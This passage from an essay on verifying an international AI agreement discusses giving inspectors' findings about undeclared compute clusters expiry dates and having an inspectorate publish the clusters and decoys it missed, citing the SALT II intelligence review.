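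Inspectors can give each finding an expiry date. MIRI's proposed agreement would require governments to update their registers of declared clusters at least every 90 days, and inspectors could renew or withdraw their finding about undeclared clusters on the same schedule. Withdrawing a finding would mean that the evidence had become too old to support the earlier figures, not that inspectors were accusing anyone.

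Inspectors can also publish their own mistakes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, reviewing the SALT II treaty of 1979, told the Senate that American reconnaissance "cannot provide absolute certainty" and that U.S. intelligence had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviets were deploying weapons. An AI inspectorate could keep a running list of the clusters and decoys it missed, with the size of each and the method that should have caught it. A minister could check the list before deciding how much weight to give the latest in a series of clean reports.
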